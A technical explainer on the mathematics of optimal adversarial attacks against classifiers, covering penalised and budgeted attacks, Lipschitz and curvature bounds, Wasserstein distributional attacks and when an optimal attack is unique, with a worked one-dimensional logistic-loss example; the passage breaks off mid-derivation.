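# Smooth classifiers and the structure of optimal adversarial attacks

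## What counts as an optimal attack, and what counts as a smooth classifier?

An adversarial attack is a small change to an input that makes a classifier err. The attacker knows the classifier, starts from an ordinary input and looks for the nearby one that does the most harm. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named the resulting inputs adversarial examples and showed how much the direction of the change matters. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, well-aimed perturbations with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet about half of them still received the right label.

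Which attack is best depends on the attacker's goal and on how perturbations are penalized. Its form, and whether it is unique, also depend on how smoothly the classifier's output changes with its input. Both "optimal" and "smooth" have several meanings in the literature, and a theorem that holds under one meaning can fail under another.

### Scores, margins and losses

A classifier computes a score F_j(x) for each class j and predicts the class with the largest score. If y is the true label of x, the margin is the true class's score minus the best rival score:

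m(x) = F_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of F_j(x).

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) calls this quantity the "prediction margin". The prediction is correct when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest scores are equal. With two classes, a single score f = F₁ − F₂ is enough. Its sign gives the label, and the boundary is the set where f(x) = 0.

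The predicted label jumps as the input crosses the decision boundary. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a classifier whose label ever changes cannot be continuous. "Smooth classifier" is therefore shorthand for one with smooth scores or a smooth loss.

The loss ℓ(x) measures how badly the classifier does on x, given its true label. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to lower the average loss, while the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes x to raise the loss. The simplest choice is the 0–1 loss, which equals 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Neural networks usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true label. With two classes, this equals log(1 + e^(−m(x))), which decreases as the margin m(x) grows.

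### Three problems for the attacker

Let x be the clean input, z the input after the attack, and ‖z − x‖ the Euclidean distance between them. The budgeted attack has a hard limit ε on that distance:

maximise ℓ(z) over all z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε.

Its main use is adversarial training, which chooses the parameters that minimize the average of these worst losses. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) explains that a small worst-case loss rules out every attack within the budget, including attacks nobody has thought of. But training has to find the worst loss first, and Brau and colleagues point out that algorithms only approximate this maximum, so they minimize a lower bound on the true worst case and lose the guarantee. The budget is also a modelling choice. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls the ball of allowed perturbations "a threat model,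 not a complete theory of perceptual similarity".

The penalised attack replaces the limit with a price:

maximise ℓ(z) − λ‖z − x‖² over all z.

The penalty weight λ multiplies the squared distance that the attacker moves the input, so a larger λ means a weaker attacker. The attacker achieves the penalised worst-case loss φ(x), which is never below ℓ(x) because the attacker can leave x unchanged and incur no penalty. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) train on φ instead of ℓ. They can't prescribe an exact amount of robustness this way, but simple gradient ascent can find the attack if the loss is smooth enough and λ is large enough.

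The third problem does without a loss:

minimise ‖z − x‖ over all z that the classifier labels differently from x.

The solution is the nearest adversarial example, and its distance from x measures how robust the classifier is at that point. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the solution in closed form for a linear score f(x) = w·x + b. The boundary is a hyperplane, so the shortest path to it is perpendicular, and the perturbation is −f(x)w/‖w‖², with length |f(x)|/‖w‖. For a network, the algorithm replaces the scores with a linear approximation, takes this step, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. On GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the perturbations it found averaged about 0.19% of the length of the image vector.

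That figure is an upper bound, because the algorithm is greedy and may miss a shorter perturbation. A lower bound needs a robustness certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation below some size changes the label. Zhao insists on this distinction because an attack can fail either when the classifier is robust or when the search is poor. Bounds on slope and on curvature both yield certificates.

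For a correctly classified input, the budgeted problem with the 0–1 loss is a yes-or-no version of the nearest-example problem, in which the attack succeeds if ε exceeds the distance to the nearest adversarial example and fails if ε is smaller. With cross-entropy, a confident error has a higher loss than a marginal one, so the budgeted attacker may have reason to continue well past the boundary. The definitions also differ on inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. Zhao counts a nearby input as adversarial if its label is not the true one, whereas the nearest-example problem requires only that the label change, possibly to the correct one.

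Practical attacks often replace the problem of interest with an easier one. Szegedy and colleagues wanted the nearest image that the classifier would give a chosen wrong label, but found the exact problem too hard. Instead, they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss towards the wrong label, and searched over the weight c until the classifier gave that label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) writes this sum with squared Euclidean distance, which makes it a penalised attack with c as λ and the negative of the loss towards the wrong label as ℓ. Szegedy and colleagues noted that the substitution would be exact for convex losses but is only approximate for neural networks, and that the nearest example might not be unique.

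### Three meanings of "smooth"

The weakest of the common requirements is a bound on slope. A function f has slope bound K, or is K-Lipschitz, if

|f(u) − f(v)| ≤ K‖u − v‖ for all u and v.

For a differentiable function on a convex domain, the smallest such K is the supremum of the gradient's length (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*). According to Brau and colleagues, every feed-forward network made of standard layers, except attention layers, has some K, but finding a useful value is much harder. Multiplying the bounds of the separate layers gives an upper bound that is usually far too large. For example, *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) mentions upper bounds of the order of 10⁶ for AlexNet, an early image classifier.

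A bound on curvature concerns how fast the gradient changes:

‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ L‖u − v‖ for all u and v.

A function that satisfies this condition is L-smooth, which is what Sinha and colleagues mean by a smooth loss. Most questions about penalised attacks depend on this property, including whether an input has exactly one best attack.

A function can have bounded slope without having bounded curvature. The ReLU function max(0, x), the most common building block of neural networks, is an example. Its slope is 0 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, so K = 1. Between −h and h the gradient changes by 1 over a distance of 2h, a rate of 1/(2h), which grows without limit as h shrinks, so no finite L can bound it. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and its gradient can jump in the same way where they meet. Applying a smooth loss does not remove these jumps. For example, if the margin is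 f(x) = max(0, x), the cross-entropy log(1 + e^(−f(x))) has slope 0 just left of zero and −1/2 just right of it.

Bounded curvature also doesn't imply bounded slope on an unbounded domain. For example, x² has L = 2, but its slope grows without limit. For images, bounded curvature does imply bounded slope, because pixel values lie in a fixed range and a gradient that changes at a limited rate over a limited distance stays bounded. Bounded slope still doesn't imply bounded curvature, since the ReLU's slope jumps at zero on any domain that contains zero in its interior, however small.

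Sinha and colleagues recommend replacing ReLUs with sigmoids or exponential linear units, which bend gradually where the ReLU has a corner. Curvature also varies among trained networks with the same architecture. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) found that adversarial training sharply lowers the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. Penalising that curvature directly produced robustness on a par with adversarial training. Training can therefore aim for a small L, though a measurement near the data is weaker than a bound that holds everywhere.

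The 0–1 loss has neither bound. Take a one-dimensional classifier that is right for x ≥ 0 and wrong for x < 0. The loss falls from 1 at −h to 0 at zero, and h can be arbitrarily small, so no K exists. No L exists either, because the loss has no gradient at the jump. Everywhere else the gradient is zero, which would wrongly suggest a flat function if we looked only there. A zero gradient also gives gradient-based attacks no direction to follow, which is one reason attacks use cross-entropy even when the aim is to cause errors.

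"Smooth" can also describe the decision boundary. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) measures how sharply a boundary bends using balls that lie inside one class's region and touch the boundary. It finds the radius of the largest such ball at each boundary point, takes the smallest of these radii over the whole boundary, and defines the curvature as one divided by that smallest radius. A flat boundary admits balls of any size, so its curvature is 0. No ball inside a wedge-shaped region can touch the tip, however small the ball is, so a boundary with a sharp corner has infinite curvature.

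A classifier can have a smooth score without a smooth boundary, or the reverse. The score f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ has curvature bound 1 everywhere, but its boundary consists of the two coordinate axes, which cross at a right angle. A score equal to x₁ on one side of the line x₁ = 0 and 2x₁ on the other has a straight boundary, but the score has a crease along it. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, read several earlier papers as suggesting that the most robust classifier has a smoother boundary than the most accurate one. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) still describes the regularity of such boundaries as not well understood in general.

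The term "smoothed classifier" can also cause confusion. It refers to the new classifier produced by randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times and takes a majority vote of the original classifier's answers. The original classifier need not be smooth in any sense.

### Attacks that move a whole distribution

An attacker who perturbs every input changes the distribution of the data. To charge for that, one needs a distance between distributions. Think of each distribution as a heap of mass, and of a coupling as a plan that says how much mass goes from each place in one heap to each place in the other. The Wasserstein distance is the least average cost over all such plans:

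W(P, Q) = inf over couplings of P and Q of E[c(X, Z)],

where c(x, z) is the cost of moving a unit of mass from x to z. With squared distance as the cost, suppose that half of the mass sits at 0 and half at 2, and that it has to end up at 1 and 3. Sending 0 to 1 and 2 to 3 costs 1 on average. Sending 0 to 3 and 2 to 1 costs (9 + 1)/2 = 5. The distance is 1. Conventions differ here: Sinha and colleagues give the name to the average cost itself, as above, while Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues take its square root and then charge the attacker for the square, which comes to the same thing. For data with labels, Sinha and colleagues make it infinitely expensive to change a label, so only the inputs move.

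The plan with the smaller total squared distance in the example is cyclically monotone, which means that reassigning the endpoints among the starting points cannot lower that total. On a line, this means that the points keep their order.

The penalised attack fits this setting closely. Let T be the attack map, the function that sends each clean input to its optimal penalised attack (where there are several, it picks one). Applied to inputs drawn from P, it produces a new distribution Q, the pushforward of P under T. Now give the attacker more freedom and allow any distribution Q at all, at a charge of λW(P, Q) with squared-distance cost. Sinha and colleagues show that

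max over Q of {E_Q[ℓ(Z)] − λW(P, Q)} = E_P[φ(X)].

An attacker who plans for the whole dataset does exactly as well as one who treats each input separately. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also confirm that the pushforward under T is a worst-case distribution.

With a hard budget, a limit on each input can restrict an attacker more than a limit on the average. Suppose there are 100 equally weighted inputs. An attacker with a per-input budget of ε = 1 can move each input by at most 1. An attacker whose average squared distance must not exceed 1 can do that too, or can leave 99 inputs alone and move the last one by 10. Pydi and Jog show that the per-input budget corresponds to a version of the Wasserstein distance that uses the longest move in the transport plan instead of the average, and that an attacker with the same budget on average is at least as strong.

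### The running example

The logistic loss in one dimension makes it possible to follow all of this by hand. The input is a single number x, the true label is +1, the classifier predicts +1 when x is positive, and

ℓ(x) = log(1 + e^(−x)).

This is the two-class cross-entropy for a classifier whose margin is the input itself. The loss is about 0.13 at x = 2, about 0.69 at the boundary x = 0 and about 2.13 at x = −2. Its derivative, −1/(1 + e^x), lies between −1 and 0 and approaches −1 as x decreases, so K = 1. The derivative also equals σ(x) − 1, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid function, so the curvature of the loss is the slope of the sigmoid. Luo and colleagues prove that the maximum slope of the sigmoid is exactly 1/4, although some of the literature gives the bound as 1. The loss therefore has L = 1/4 and reaches that curvature only at x = 0, on the decision boundary.

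## How does a penalty on size change the optimal attack?

Under a hard limit, the attacker can move an input up to a distance ε without penalty, but no further. When the penalty instead grows with distance, the attacker compares how fast the loss rises as the input moves with how fast the penalty rises. The shape of the penalty therefore determines which inputs move and how the total movement is divided among them.

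### The attack to first order

Write δ = z − x for the perturbation and g = ∇ℓ(x) for the gradient of the loss at the clean input. Over a short distance the loss rises by about g·δ. If the attacker pays λ‖δ‖^p for some p > 1, the approximate problem is

maximise g·δ − λ‖δ‖^p over all δ.

The charge depends only on the length of δ, so the attacker picks the direction that makes g·δ largest, which is the direction of g itself. That leaves the length r, and the quantity to maximise is ‖g‖r − λr^p. The gain grows at the constant rate ‖g‖. The charge grows at the rate pλr^(p−1), which is zero at the start and increases from there. The two rates meet at

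r = (‖g‖/(pλ))^(1/(p−1)).

At that length the charge eats up a fraction 1/p of the increase in loss.

With a squared penalty (p = 2), the optimal perturbation is g/(2λ), which has length ‖g‖/(2λ). An input where the loss is twice as steep therefore moves twice as far. The penalty equals half of the increase in loss, so the attacker's net gain is ‖g‖²/(4λ).

Other exponents weaken or exaggerate this proportionality. Take two inputs, one with a gradient four times as long as the other. The steeper one moves 16 times as far at p = 1.5, four times as far at p = 2, twice as far at p = 3 and only 1.15 times as far at p = 11. As p grows further, both lengths tend to 1 for any nonzero gradients, because r^p tends to 0 for any r below 1 and to infinity for any r above 1. The penalty therefore becomes a hard cap on distance at 1. Writing the penalty as λ(‖δ‖/ε)^p puts the cap at ε and recovers the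 budgeted attack.

As p falls towards 1, the exponent 1/(p−1) grows without limit, so the optimal length tends to zero if ‖g‖ is below λ and to infinity if ‖g‖ is above it. At p = 1, the net gain in this approximation is (‖g‖ − λ)r, which is linear in r, so the attacker does best either by leaving the input unchanged or by increasing r without limit.

The fast gradient method, a standard one-step attack, solves the same linear problem with a limit on size instead of a penalty. In the form that Sinha and colleagues give, it maximises g·δ over perturbations δ of size at most ε. With Euclidean distance, the solution is εg/‖g‖. (The better-known "sign" version limits the change to each pixel instead, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss.) The squared penalty gives a perturbation in the same direction but of a different length. The fast gradient method moves every input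 by ε, even where the loss is almost flat and the move barely raises it.

If the loss has curvature bound L, the linear approximation misstates the change in loss from a perturbation of size r by at most Lr²/2. With the squared penalty, this error is at most a fraction L/(4λ) of the estimated gain in loss. The running example has L = 1/4, so at λ = 0.5 the error is at most one eighth of the estimated gain.

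### The slope that counts is the one at the endpoint

For the squared charge an exact condition is available too. At the best attack T(x), the gradient of ℓ(z) − λ‖z − x‖² with respect to z must vanish, provided that the loss is differentiable there and no limit on the input's range gets in the way. The gradient of the charge is 2λ(z − x), so

T(x) = x + ∇ℓ(T(x))/(2λ).

This looks just like the first-order attack, except that it uses the gradient at the endpoint T(x) instead of at the starting point x. The slope at the endpoint therefore determines the length of the move. Numerical analysts call such a step implicit, because the unknown T(x) appears on both sides of the equation.

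Gradient ascent reaches such a point gradually. In the version from Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, z starts at x and each step adds a small multiple of ∇ℓ(z) − 2λ(z − x). The second term is zero at first, so the input follows the gradient of the loss. As the input moves away from x, the second term grows and pulls it back. The process stops where the two terms cancel, which is the condition above. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) derives the corresponding condition for a whole distribution by setting the gradient with respect to the map T to zero.

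The condition is necessary but not sufficient for an optimal attack, because every local maximum, local minimum and saddle point satisfies it. Whether only one point satisfies it depends on how λ compares with L.

It also bounds the attack. If the loss has slope bound K, no optimal attack is longer than K/(2λ).

In the running example, ℓ(x) = log(1 + e^(−x)) and the derivative is −1/(1 + e^x). At λ = 0.5 the factor 2λ equals 1, and the condition becomes

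T(x) = x − 1/(1 + e^(T(x))).

The optimal move has no simple closed form, but repeated substitution finds it. For x = 1, the slope at the starting point gives a move of 0.269. Recomputing the move from the slope at the point it reaches gives 0.325, then 0.337, and the sequence converges to 0.341.

| Clean input x | First-order move | Exact move | Endpoint T(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.731 | 0.866 | −1.866 |
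| 1 | 0.269 | 0.341 | 0.659 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 3.982 |

All three inputs move left, towards higher loss. The exact moves are longer than the first-order ones because this loss gets steeper to the left. The relative difference is largest for the input at 1, where the first-order move is about a fifth too short. Even so, the first-order attack achieves only a slightly lower penalised value than the optimal one. At x = −1, the values are 1.627 and 1.635.

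The table also shows that the attacker barely moves the input at 4, which is safely correct. The input at −1 is already wrong but moves the furthest, because the loss is steepest there. Of the inputs that start on the correct side, only those below 0.5 end on the wrong side, because T(0.5) = 0. An attacker who wanted to cause errors would distribute the changes quite differently.

### A charge proportional to distance

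The linear penalty λ‖z − x‖ grows by the same amount with each unit of distance. The squared penalty is almost zero for very short moves, so the attacker always moves the input unless the gradient of the loss is zero. With the linear penalty, the best response can be to leave the input unchanged even when the gradient is nonzero.

When is it the best response everywhere? Exactly when the loss has slope at most λ, and the proof takes only a few lines. Staying put is optimal at x if no other point z offers a better net value:

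ℓ(z) − λ‖z − x‖ ≤ ℓ(x) for all z.

Rearranging gives ℓ(z) − ℓ(x) ≤ λ‖z − x‖. If this holds for every pair of points, it also holds with x and z swapped, so ℓ(x) − ℓ(z) ≤ λ‖z − x‖. Together, the two inequalities give |ℓ(z) − ℓ(x)| ≤ λ‖z − x‖, which is the definition of slope bound λ. Conversely, if the loss has slope bound λ, no move can raise it by more than the penalty for that move, so staying put is optimal at every input.

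This argument doesn't use gradients, so it holds for ReLU networks as well as smooth ones. It also holds for any distance measure, as long as the slope bound and the penalty use the same one. The argument also implies that the smallest penalty coefficient at which the attacker gains nothing by perturbing any input is K, the smallest slope bound of the loss. For coefficients of K or more, the penalised worst-case loss φ under the linear penalty equals ℓ.

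If the attack stays put at a single input, rather than at every input, this only means that the loss never rises above a cone with its tip at that input and sides of slope λ. The loss may still be much steeper than λ further away.

In the running example, K = 1. When λ ≥ 1, the attacker does not move any input. When λ < 1, the attack is unbounded from every starting point, because far to the left the loss grows by almost 1 per unit of distance while the penalty grows by only λ. This includes inputs where the first-order analysis predicts no move. At x = 4 with λ = 0.5, for example, the slope is 0.018, far below λ, and any move to the left shorter than 8 adds more penalty than loss. A move of exactly 8 adds equal amounts of each, because the loss at −4 is 4 higher than the loss at 4 and the penalty is 0.5 × 8 = 4. Every longer move adds more loss than penalty, and the difference grows without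 limit.

Real inputs have a limited range, so an attack that would otherwise send an input to infinity sends it to the edge of that range instead. Suppose that the input in the example must stay between −3 and 5, and keep λ = 0.5. The attack then moves every input below 3 to −3 and leaves every input above 3 unchanged, so no input ends up between −3 and 3. Two inputs just either side of 3 end up about 6 apart, whereas the squared penalty at the same λ moved neighbouring inputs by similar amounts.

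### When the attacker only counts errors

The 0–1 loss has no useful gradient, so neither the first-order formula nor the endpoint condition helps to find its optimal attacks, but these attacks are still easy to describe.

*Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) studies a two-class classifier that predicts the sign of a continuous score. The attacker may move each input by at most ε, which is below 1, and scores 1 for each error, weighted by how often the input occurs. Without a penalty, the attacker has no reason to leave in place an input that is already misclassified or one that is too far from the boundary to flip. Pinot and colleagues therefore subtract λ times one of two penalties from the attacker's score, with λ between 0 and 1. The norm penalty is the average distance moved. The mass penalty is the fraction of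 inputs moved, regardless of distance, and is meant to model an attacker who can query the classifier only a limited number of times.

Their two lemmas show that, under either penalty, the attacker's best response is to move only the correctly classified inputs that lie within ε of the other side of the boundary. Under the norm penalty, the attacker moves each of these to its nearest point on the boundary, which counts as an error because a score of exactly zero matches neither label. The mass penalty lets the attacker move them anywhere across the boundary, within the cap.

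The proofs treat each kind of input separately. If an input is already misclassified, the attacker earns the full 1 by leaving it in place, and moving it would only add a penalty. If a correct input is out of reach of the boundary, the attacker earns 0 wherever the input is moved, so it also stays in place. If a correct input is within reach, at distance d from the boundary, the attacker earns 1 − λd under the norm penalty by taking the shortest path, and less on any longer path. Under the mass penalty, the attacker earns 1 − λ at every point across the boundary and so has no preference among them. Ties are also possible under the norm penalty, as stated in the proof of the lemma, because a curved boundary can have several nearest points.

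Pinot and colleagues add that exact projection onto a complicated boundary may be too hard to compute in practice. An attacker who accepts any endpoint in a small ball around the projection will often produce an attack that is optimal, or nearly so, under both penalties. (They use the lemmas to show that no pair of fixed strategies, one for the classifier and one for the attacker, is stable under either penalty.)

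Without the cap, only the penalty limits how far the attacker moves a point. The attacker gains 1 from an error, so crossing the boundary at distance d is worthwhile under the linear penalty if λd < 1, or d < 1/λ. Under the squared penalty, the condition is λd² < 1, or d < 1/√λ. These limits are 4 and 2 at λ = 0.25, and 0.25 and 0.5 at λ = 4. In the game of Pinot and colleagues, the penalty's limit has no effect because λ is below 1, so 1/λ is above 1, and the cap is smaller than 1/λ.

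Under the 0–1 loss, if the attacker moves an input at all, any penalty that increases with distance leads to the nearest adversarial example. The penalty's exponent affects only which inputs are worth attacking. This is also consistent with the result on linear penalties. The 0–1 loss has no finite slope bound, so no λ should be large enough to stop every attack, and indeed, at any λ, the attacker still moves correctly classified inputs that are closer to the boundary than 1/λ.

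### One budget for a whole dataset

So far the penalty weight λ has been given. It can also arise from a budget, if the budget applies to the whole dataset. Suppose the attacker can replace the data distribution P with any distribution Q whose squared Wasserstein distance from P, W(P, Q), is at most ρ. A larger move on one input then leaves less of the budget for the others, so the problem no longer splits into separate problems for each input.

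A price splits it again. Take any permitted Q and any λ ≥ 0. Since ρ − W(P, Q) is not negative,

E_Q[ℓ(Z)] ≤ E_Q[ℓ(Z)] − λW(P, Q) + λρ ≤ λρ + E_P[φ(X)],

where φ is the penalised worst-case loss at price λ. The second inequality follows from the previous section's result for an attacker who pays λ per unit of transport. Every λ therefore gives an upper limit on what the shared budget can do. Sinha and colleagues state the full duality for continuous losses and costs: the lowest of these limits is exact, so

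max over Q with W(P, Q) ≤ ρ of E_Q[ℓ(Z)] = min over λ ≥ 0 of {λρ + E_P[φ(X)]}.

(The maximum becomes a supremum if no distribution attains it, and the minimum becomes an infimum if no λ attains it.) The minimising λ is a Lagrange multiplier, equal to the rate at which the worst-case average loss rises with the budget ρ. The same λ applies to every input, so at the optimum the attacker cannot raise the average loss by shifting a little of the budget from one input to another.

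In the running example, with equal weight on the inputs −1, 1 and 4, a shared budget lets the attacker raise the average loss more than a budget per input does. The attacks at λ = 0.5 use an average squared distance of 0.289 and raise the average loss from 0.548 to 0.815. By the inequality above, no other attack with that shared budget does better. If the attacker can instead move each input by at most √0.289 ≈ 0.537, moving all three that far uses the same average squared distance. But the average loss reaches only 0.750, because a third of the total squared distance goes to the input at 4, whose loss hardly rises.

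If the attacker maximizes the number of errors under a shared budget, it flips the inputs nearest to the boundary first and continues until the budget runs out. For example, if four correctly classified inputs lie at distances 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, an average squared budget of 0.3125, or 1.25 in total, is just enough to flip the first two, which require squared perturbation sizes of 0.25 and 1. With the corresponding limit of about 0.56 on each input, the attacker can flip only the first. A penalty with any λ strictly between 1/4 and 1 leads the attacker to flip the same two inputs as the shared budget, since the break-even distance 1/√λ then lies between 1 and 2.

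The budget may run out partway through a flip. With a total budget of 3.25, the attacker has 2 left after the first two flips, but the third requires 4. The optimal attack then sends half of the third input's mass across the boundary. This requires a distribution, because a map that sends each input to one place cannot split the mass. The corresponding penalty is exactly 1/4, which puts the third input at the break-even distance, so the penalised attacker is indifferent between moving it and leaving it.

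### Attacks proportional to the gradient

For small budgets the multiplier has an explicit form. To first order, each input moves by ‖g‖/(2λ), where g is its own gradient, so the average squared distance is E‖g‖²/(4λ²). Write G for the root-mean-square length of the gradient over the dataset, and ε for √ρ. Setting the expenditure equal to ε² gives λ = G/(2ε), and the perturbation of each input becomes

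δ = εg/G.

The fast gradient method divides each input's gradient by its own length, while this attack divides every gradient by a typical length for the whole dataset. This attack raises the average loss by about εG, where G is the root-mean-square of ‖g‖, and the fast gradient method raises it by about ε times the mean of ‖g‖. A root-mean-square is never smaller than a mean, and the two are equal only if all the gradients have the same length. To first order, then, a shared budget helps only when gradient lengths vary.

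*Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) generalizes this result to Wasserstein distances built on the p-th power of distance. The length of the best small perturbation is proportional to ‖g‖^(1/(p−1)), the same power as for the penalty λ‖δ‖^p. In the limit p = ∞, every input's perturbation has the same length, which reproduces the fast gradient method. The theorem requires only a bound on the slope of the loss, not on its curvature.

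They turned the formula into an attack that takes 50 small steps and rescales the perturbations to keep the dataset as a whole within its budget. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, using classifiers from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist attacks with a budget per image. They compared it with AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of per-image attacks. The table shows the average accuracy that remained under a limit of 8/255 on the largest pixel change and a Euclidean limit of 1/2. For the shared budgets, these limits apply to the root mean square of the perturbation sizes over the test set.

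| Budget | Loss the attacker raises | Largest pixel change, 8/255 | Euclidean, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per image (AutoAttack) | several | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| Shared | cross-entropy | 61.32% | 74.62% |
| Shared | DLR | 79.00% | 78.69% |
| Shared | ReDLR | 45.46% | 61.69% |

A shared budget is at least as strong as a per-image budget of the same size, so the two shared attacks that did worse on the pixel limit must have fallen short of the optimal shared attack. The table suggests that their loss functions are the cause. DLR, the "difference of logits ratio", takes the difference between the true class's score and the highest score among the other classes, and divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. ReDLR is identical on images that the network classifies correctly and is zero on those it gets wrong. Switching from DLR to ReDLR reduced the remaining accuracy from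 79.00% to 45.46%. With the other losses, the attacker keeps using the shared budget on images that are already misclassified, just as the attacker in the running example used most of its budget on the input at −1. This waste is harmless under a per-image budget, because the budget left over from one image cannot be used on another.

The 45.46% is only an upper limit, since a better search might find more errors. The first-order formula is also accurate only over a limited range. Bai and colleagues report that it underestimates the attacked loss for most of the networks at 8/255.

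*Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) compared the two budgets on five RobustBench networks, again at 8/255. For all five, accuracy was 14 to 18 percentage points lower under the shared budget than under the per-image budget. The oldest network correctly classified 57.05% of the test images under the per-image attack and 42.99% under the shared one. Another 20 epochs of training against shared-budget attacks raised these figures to 59.99% and 50.53%. This training improved all five networks' accuracy under the shared budget, by 1.15 to 9.66 points, but the three that had originally trained on extra data lost 1.43 to 3.05 points under the per-image budget.

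That training had to account for the coupling between inputs, because the typical gradient length depends on the whole dataset and changes whenever the network does. Bai and colleagues estimated this length from a random tenth of the training images and gave each batch a share of the budget in proportion to its own gradients. Training at a fixed λ avoids both steps, because each input can then be attacked without reference to the others. But as Bai and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper, a fixed λ may be right for some budget but isn't guaranteed to be close to right for the intended one. To first order, the attack at a fixed λ uses a budget of E‖g‖²/(4λ²), so if training halves the gradients, the budget falls to a quarter.

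## When does an input have exactly one optimal attack?

An input has exactly one optimal attack if 2λ is larger than L. Subtracting the penalty λ‖z − x‖² curves the attacker's objective downwards at a rate of 2λ in every direction, while the loss can curve it upwards at a rate of at most L, so the objective curves downwards everywhere and has a single maximum. If 2λ is not larger than L, the endpoint condition T(x) = x + ∇ℓ(T(x))/(2λ) can have several solutions, and more than one of them can be optimal.

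### The condition λ > L/2

Write h(z) = ℓ(z) − λ‖z − x‖² for the attacker's objective. Its gradient is ∇ℓ(z) − 2λ(z − x), so for any two points u and v

(∇h(u) − ∇h(v))·(u − v) = (∇ℓ(u) − ∇ℓ(v))·(u − v) − 2λ‖u − v‖² ≤ −(2λ − L)‖u − v‖².

The inequality holds because ∇ℓ(u) − ∇ℓ(v) is at most L‖u − v‖ long. Let μ = 2λ − L, which is positive when λ > L/2. Integrating along the line from u to v gives

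h(v) ≤ h(u) + ∇h(u)·(v − u) − (μ/2)‖v − u‖².

A function with this property is strongly concave. The last term makes h fall to −∞ in every direction, so h has a maximum. If u is a maximum, then ∇h(u) = 0, and every other point v has a value at least (μ/2)‖v − u‖² lower. The optimal attack therefore exists and is unique. It remains unique if inputs must stay in a convex range, such as pixel values between 0 and 1, because the midpoint of two maxima would have a higher value than either.

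By the same inequality, any attack whose penalised value is within η of the best lies within √(2η/μ) of the optimal attack T(x).

Gradient ascent finds T(x) quickly. With step size 1/(2λ), the terms in z_k cancel and each step becomes

z_{k+1} = x + ∇ℓ(z_k)/(2λ),

which is the repeated substitution that solved the running example in the previous section. Since T(x) satisfies the same equation, the distance to T(x) shrinks by a factor of at least 2λ/L per step. This is what a linear rate means. In the running example at λ = 0.5, the guaranteed factor is 4, and the errors from x = 1 are 0.341, 0.072, 0.016 and 0.004. If λ is only 1% above L/2, ten steps are guaranteed to remove only about a tenth of the error.

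Sinha and colleagues write the condition as γ > L, where γ is their penalty weight. Their theory assumes a transport cost with curvature of at least 1, such as ½‖z − x‖². With this cost, the penalty γ · ½‖z − x‖² equals λ‖z − x‖² when λ = γ/2, so γ > L is the same condition as λ > L/2. But their experiments use the full squared distance, and there γ > L sets the threshold twice as high as necessary for uniqueness. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also penalize the full squared distance and state the condition as λ > L/2.

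The inequality has to be strict in general. For example, if ℓ(z) = (L/2)z² in one dimension and λ = L/2, the squared terms cancel and leave h(z) = Lxz − Lx²/2, which is a straight line. Every point is then optimal when x = 0, and no optimal attack exists for any other x.

The previous section showed that no attack is longer than K/(2λ), so under the condition λ > L/2 every attack is shorter than K/L. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues object that a λ this large keeps the attacks close to the clean inputs, and that training against them becomes almost the same as ordinary training. How serious this problem is depends on L, which can be very large for neural networks.

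### Only upward curvature matters

The proof needs an upper limit on (∇ℓ(u) − ∇ℓ(v))·(u − v) but no lower limit, so a loss can curve downwards arbitrarily sharply without creating a second optimal attack. If the loss is concave, the attack is unique for every λ > 0, even for −|z|, which has a kink at zero and therefore no finite L.

An upward crease has the opposite effect. Suppose the loss is max(0, z) and the clean input is x = −1/(4λ). Staying put gives the attacker a value of 0. Moving right by 1/(2λ) raises the loss to 1/(4λ) but incurs a penalty of 1/(4λ), so it also gives 0. The two attacks tie, and such an input exists for every λ, however large.

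(Gradient ascent does depend on downward curvature, because a long step can overshoot a narrow peak. With a one-sided bound the attack is still unique, but finding it may take shorter steps.)

The benefit of the one-sided version depends on which way real losses curve. Cross-entropy with linear scores is convex, so all of its curvature is upward. For networks, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, split the loss's matrix of second derivatives into a part that never curves downward and a part that shrinks as the network's errors shrink. They also plotted the loss around several CIFAR-10 training images, along the directions of most extreme curvature. The loss looked locally convex after ten epochs of adversarial training, but not after one. If this is typical, most of the curvature of a trained network's loss is upward and the one-sided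 version gains little, but plots around a few training images are limited evidence.

### An input with two optimal attacks

The running example has L = 1/4, so its threshold is λ = 1/8. Below that value, the input x = 1/(4λ) always has two optimal attacks. To see why, rewrite the loss as

log(1 + e^(−z)) = −z/2 + log(2 cosh(z/2)).

Expanding the penalty produces the term 2λxz, which equals z/2 at this input and cancels the −z/2. What remains is

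h(z) = log(2 cosh(z/2)) − λz² − 1/(16λ),

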